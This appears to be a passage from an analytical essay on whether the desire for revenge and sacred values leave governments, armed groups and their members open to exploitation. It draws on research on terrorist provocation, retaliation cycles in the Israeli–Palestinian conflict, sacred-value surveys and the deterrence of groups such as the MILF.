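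None of this shows that vengeful countries end up worse off. Suppose a country's reputation for revenge prevents two attacks that would each have done 10 units of damage, but its people's anger leads it into one extra war. The country comes out ahead if the war does 15 units of damage and behind if it does 30. Stein's result concerns the extra war. To measure exploitation, researchers would also need to know how many attacks the reputation had prevented and how much damage the war had done.

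If someone is exploiting these citizens, it may be their own leader. Suppose a president expects a war to win him an election, and knows that voters will support it if he reminds them of an old humiliation. Calculating voters would have considered what they stood to lose and refused. Angry voters support the war and keep him in office, though their taxes fund it and some of them die in it.

### Provocation by armed groups

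An outside enemy can also exploit this anger. Carter (2012), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, points out that states nearly always have far greater resources than the armed groups that fight them. A group that can't defeat a government may still be able to provoke it into using its strength in ways that harm it.

Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, describe provocation as one strategy, in which a terrorist group attacks to draw a military response that harms civilians in the group's home territory. These civilians are often much less hostile to the government than the group is, but if soldiers wreck their homes, they may decide that the extremists were right. For years, the Spanish government responded to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the wider Basque community. According to Kydd and Walter, this turned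 many Basques against the government even if they disapproved of the attacks. Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, similarly argues that extremists want a disproportionate response because it drives moderates towards them.

*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models this strategy mathematically. In the model, an extremist faction competes with a moderate one for popular support and decides whether to attack the government. The government's response can help the extremists by damaging the economy, which leaves people with less to lose from a conflict. The response can also change what people believe about the government.

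Suppose the people of a province think there is a 50 per cent chance that the government cares about them. After an attack, a government that cares would bomb a village 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because of bad information, while one that doesn't care would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the government bombs a village, people lower their estimate that it cares to 20 per cent. If it makes careful arrests instead, they raise it to 80 per cent, and the extremists could lose support by having attacked. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson likewise find that provocation can succeed but doesn't have to.

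Kydd and Walter argue that provocation needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". If a government is willing to commit genocide, its response will destroy the people the group provoking it hopes to recruit. If it is so committed to human rights that it won't harm civilians, the group can't provoke it. That restraint protects the government from provocation whether it comes from calculation or from a principle the government won't trade away.

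Provocation can work even if the government isn't angry. In the village example, the government might bomb because careful arrests are expensive and it doesn't care who gets hurt. When Washington University in St. Louis announced the model, Bueno de Mesquita said that governments need to reduce the threat without seeming indifferent to the population's welfare, which is especially hard when the attackers live within an ethnic or religious enclave.

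We can tell whether anger has made a government exploitable by comparing its response with what a calm government would have done. Suppose each future attack would do 10 units of damage. Careful arrests would leave the government facing four more attacks, while a bombing campaign would create new recruits and leave it facing six. A purely instrumental government makes the arrests and suffers 40 units of damage. A vengeful one bombs and suffers 60, so its desire for revenge adds 20. But if bombing also deterred other groups from carrying out three attacks, the damage would fall to 30, and a calm government would bomb too. Kydd and Walter accept that a large military response can sometimes improve a country's security in this way.

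A calm leader may also give in to an angry public. Voters can see an airstrike but not an informer inside a terrorist cell, so a democratic leader may choose the airstrike to show he is acting. Kydd and Walter therefore suspect that democracies are easier to provoke than other governments. The airstrike may serve the leader's own interest, but if it creates more enemies than it kills, the public's anger has still harmed the country.

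Kydd and Walter think the United States was "ripe for provocation" in September 2001. In a 2004 videotape, Osama bin Laden boasted that al-Qaida had found it "easy for us to provoke this administration", though he had an obvious reason to present events as his own plan. That year, the International Institute for Strategic Studies reported that the invasion of Iraq had greatly helped al-Qaida's recruitment and fundraising. Kydd and Walter also note that Bush's officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein before the attacks, so the public's anger may have helped officials win support for the invasion without being their main reason for it.

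A similar problem affects *Propaganda of the Deed* (2025), a Social Science Space opinion article that describes Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 as a trap. Its author suggests that Benjamin Netanyahu was willing to fall into it, possibly because he saw a chance to gain territory. This is a guess about his motives, but if it were right, the harsh response would be poor evidence that anger had made him easy to manipulate.

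Armed groups can also exploit their own members. Kydd and Walter point out that volunteers for suicide attacks may want to avenge a relative or earn a reward in the afterlife, while the organisations that send them usually have political aims. They cite Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. The concessions may have had other causes, but if the attacks helped win them, the organisations achieved political aims through their volunteers' deaths. A recruiter who knows that a young man wants to avenge his brother can persuade him to carry out an attack that a purely instrumental recruit would refuse.

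### Whose reprisals are predictable

A group can plan a provocation only if it can predict the response. Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, tested how predictable each side was during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. They used daily death counts for each side until January 2005 to check whether recent deaths on one side helped predict deaths on the other. Economists call this relationship "Granger causality", although it doesn't prove that one event caused another.

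They found that Israeli deaths helped to predict later Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that Palestinian deaths were 30 to 40 per cent above average in the week after a fatal attack on Israelis. More than 3,200 Palestinians died over the period, or about 14 a week, so the increase was roughly four to six deaths. They suggest that the Palestinians, as the weaker side, may have done best to respond at random, much as a player does in rock-paper-scissors.

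An earlier draft, Jaeger and Paserman (2005), describes several effects that could offset one another. Killing militants might make others want revenge, but it might also frighten them or leave them less able to attack. If revenge led to three extra attacks and the other two effects together prevented three, the data would show no response. Revenge could therefore have strongly motivated the Palestinians even if the number of Israeli deaths didn't change.

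*Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, 2010) used a larger dataset and included rocket fire. It confirmed that Israel retaliated, but found that the Palestinians did too. Palestinian rocket fire increased sharply after Israel killed Palestinians. Palestinians also became more likely to kill at least one Israeli, though the number of Israelis killed didn't rise.

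The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Most rockets kill nobody. If one rocket in 100 kills someone, an increase from 20 rockets a week to 40 raises the expected number of deaths only from 0.2 to 0.4, so a reprisal that is obvious in rocket counts might not show up in death counts. The larger data set also made weaker patterns easier to detect and covered a different period of the conflict.

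Jaeger and Paserman narrowed the disagreement when they later found that Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian leaders led to more Palestinian violence, although Israeli deaths fell for a time. So the Palestinians seem to have tried to retaliate, even if they often failed to kill anyone. This weakens the argument that they protected themselves by acting at random.

Timing can mislead researchers too. If the Israeli army learns that a group is planning an attack and kills one of its members, the attack may go ahead a few days later. The attack would look like revenge in the daily figures, although the group had planned it before the killing.

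Even if researchers measured a cycle of retaliation perfectly, that wouldn't establish that either side was exploitable, because deterrence also requires predictable reprisals. To show exploitation, they would need to find that Palestinian groups gained from drawing Israeli reprisals, or at least that Israel lost more by retaliating than it would have by responding calmly.

Jaeger, Paserman and other economists found in opinion polls that Israeli violence made Palestinians less supportive of peace talks and of Fatah, the more moderate of the main parties. But the effect disappeared within three months. Attacks on Israelis moved little support from Fatah to more radical groups, although Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad could use them to take support from each other. A radical faction might therefore benefit from an attack even if it harmed Palestinians as a whole.

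These results suggest that Israeli reprisals produced fewer lasting recruits than a provocation strategy would need. The reprisals also seem to have done little to protect Israelis. Jaeger and Paserman found no sign that Israeli violence deterred attacks or left Palestinian groups less able to carry them out, apart from the short-term effect of targeted killings. They warn that their methods provide little evidence about long-run effects. Both sides could point to later successes, such as Israel's removal of its settlements from Gaza for the Palestinians and a large fall in deaths for the Israelis.

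### Goals that money can't buy

The desire for revenge can fade, but some people in the same conflict refuse on principle to give up land or rights. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for material benefits. Scott Atran and his colleagues use the term "devoted actors" for people who will make great sacrifices for such values and for the group that shares them.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007) tested how such people respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. Some saw only this basic deal, others saw it with a large material benefit added, and the rest saw it with an added symbolic concession by the other side over something that side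 held sacred.

Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, adding the material benefit made opposition to the deal more violent. The symbolic concession reduced that opposition, although it brought no material gain. A purely instrumental person should never like a deal less because it includes extra money. The man who wouldn't sell his farm for $500,000 would have ignored the offer, but these people seem to have taken the extra money as an insult.

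In *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*, Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect in another dispute. A small minority of the Iranians they surveyed treated nuclear energy as sacred, and offering them material incentives made them more opposed to giving it up. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this is weaker support than a replication by an independent team would be.

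The surveys may also exaggerate how fixed these values are. People lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary deal, and someone who hopes for a better offer has reason to say that no offer would be enough. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner found that people who claimed they would never trade a value sometimes changed their minds after trying to think of exceptions. Their participants weren't living through a war, though. Gómez and colleagues (2017) interviewed people who had fought on the front lines in Iraq and found that some said they would put a sacred value before even their families. These fighters had already risked their lives, so their answers are harder to dismiss as empty talk.

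A settler who turns down money that would have left him better off loses by it, but he isn't necessarily exploited, because the other side may also lose when there is no deal. His refusal is useful to an opponent who doesn't want a deal. Suppose a government wants to keep a disputed valley but needs to seem generous. It could publicly offer the people who hold the valley sacred $1 billion for their claim, knowing that they will refuse in disgust where purely instrumental claimants might accept. It could then keep its money and blame them for the failure of the talks.

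One side could also use symbolic concessions to gain something valuable while giving up little. Suppose an apology persuaded refugees to accept a settlement worth much less than purely instrumental refugees would have demanded. They would have lost by the measure used here, though they might value the apology more than the money. Ginges and colleagues found that symbolic concessions reduced violent opposition to a deal, but they didn't show that anyone would actually sign a deal that traded money for an apology.

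### Threatening what a devoted group wants

Threats may work on a devoted group even if money can't buy it off. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argue that many terrorists can be deterred, even if some are willing to die.

A major attack depends on many people, and some of them care much less about the cause than the bomber does. A banker who moves money for the group may fear prison, and a landlord may fear losing his building. Trager and Zagorcheva think threats against such people work best early in the long preparation for an attack. Even if the group's leaders remain fixated on their goal, they can't easily carry out an attack without these people's help.

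A government can also threaten the group's political goals. Trager and Zagorcheva discuss the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. They recommend granting some of the MILF's political demands, then threatening to withdraw those concessions if the group cooperates with al-Qaida or with Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network in South-East Asia.

Suppose such a movement values its new political rights at 50 and would gain 10 by sheltering foreign militants. If the government has a 40 per cent chance of finding out and would then cancel the rights, the movement would lose an average of 20 by sheltering them, so it does better to turn them away. Threatening its members' lives might have achieved nothing, but the threat to cancel the rights works better the more strongly members are attached to the political goal.

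Trager and Zagorcheva, like Schelling, say that deterrence requires some common interest. They describe deterrence as a kind of bargain in which the government must both offer something and threaten to take it away. The movement must also believe that it will keep its rights if it complies.

Effective offers can be hard to design. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* examines Israeli actions towards Palestinians and argues that rewarding people for abstaining from terrorism can be effective in some circumstances. But small numbers of conciliatory actions led to more terrorism during the First Intifada, which began in 1987, and in the calmer years that followed.

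The Philippine case is better evidence that a government can influence a devoted group than that it can exploit one. In 2014, the MILF signed a peace agreement with the government, and a new autonomous region followed in 2019. If the movement gave up foreign allies to win self-rule, it probably gained from the exchange, and a purely instrumental movement might well have done the same. The government would have exploited the movement's devotion if it had used the threat to take far more than a purely instrumental one would have given, for example by making the movement surrender its weapons and most of its land to keep control of one holy site.
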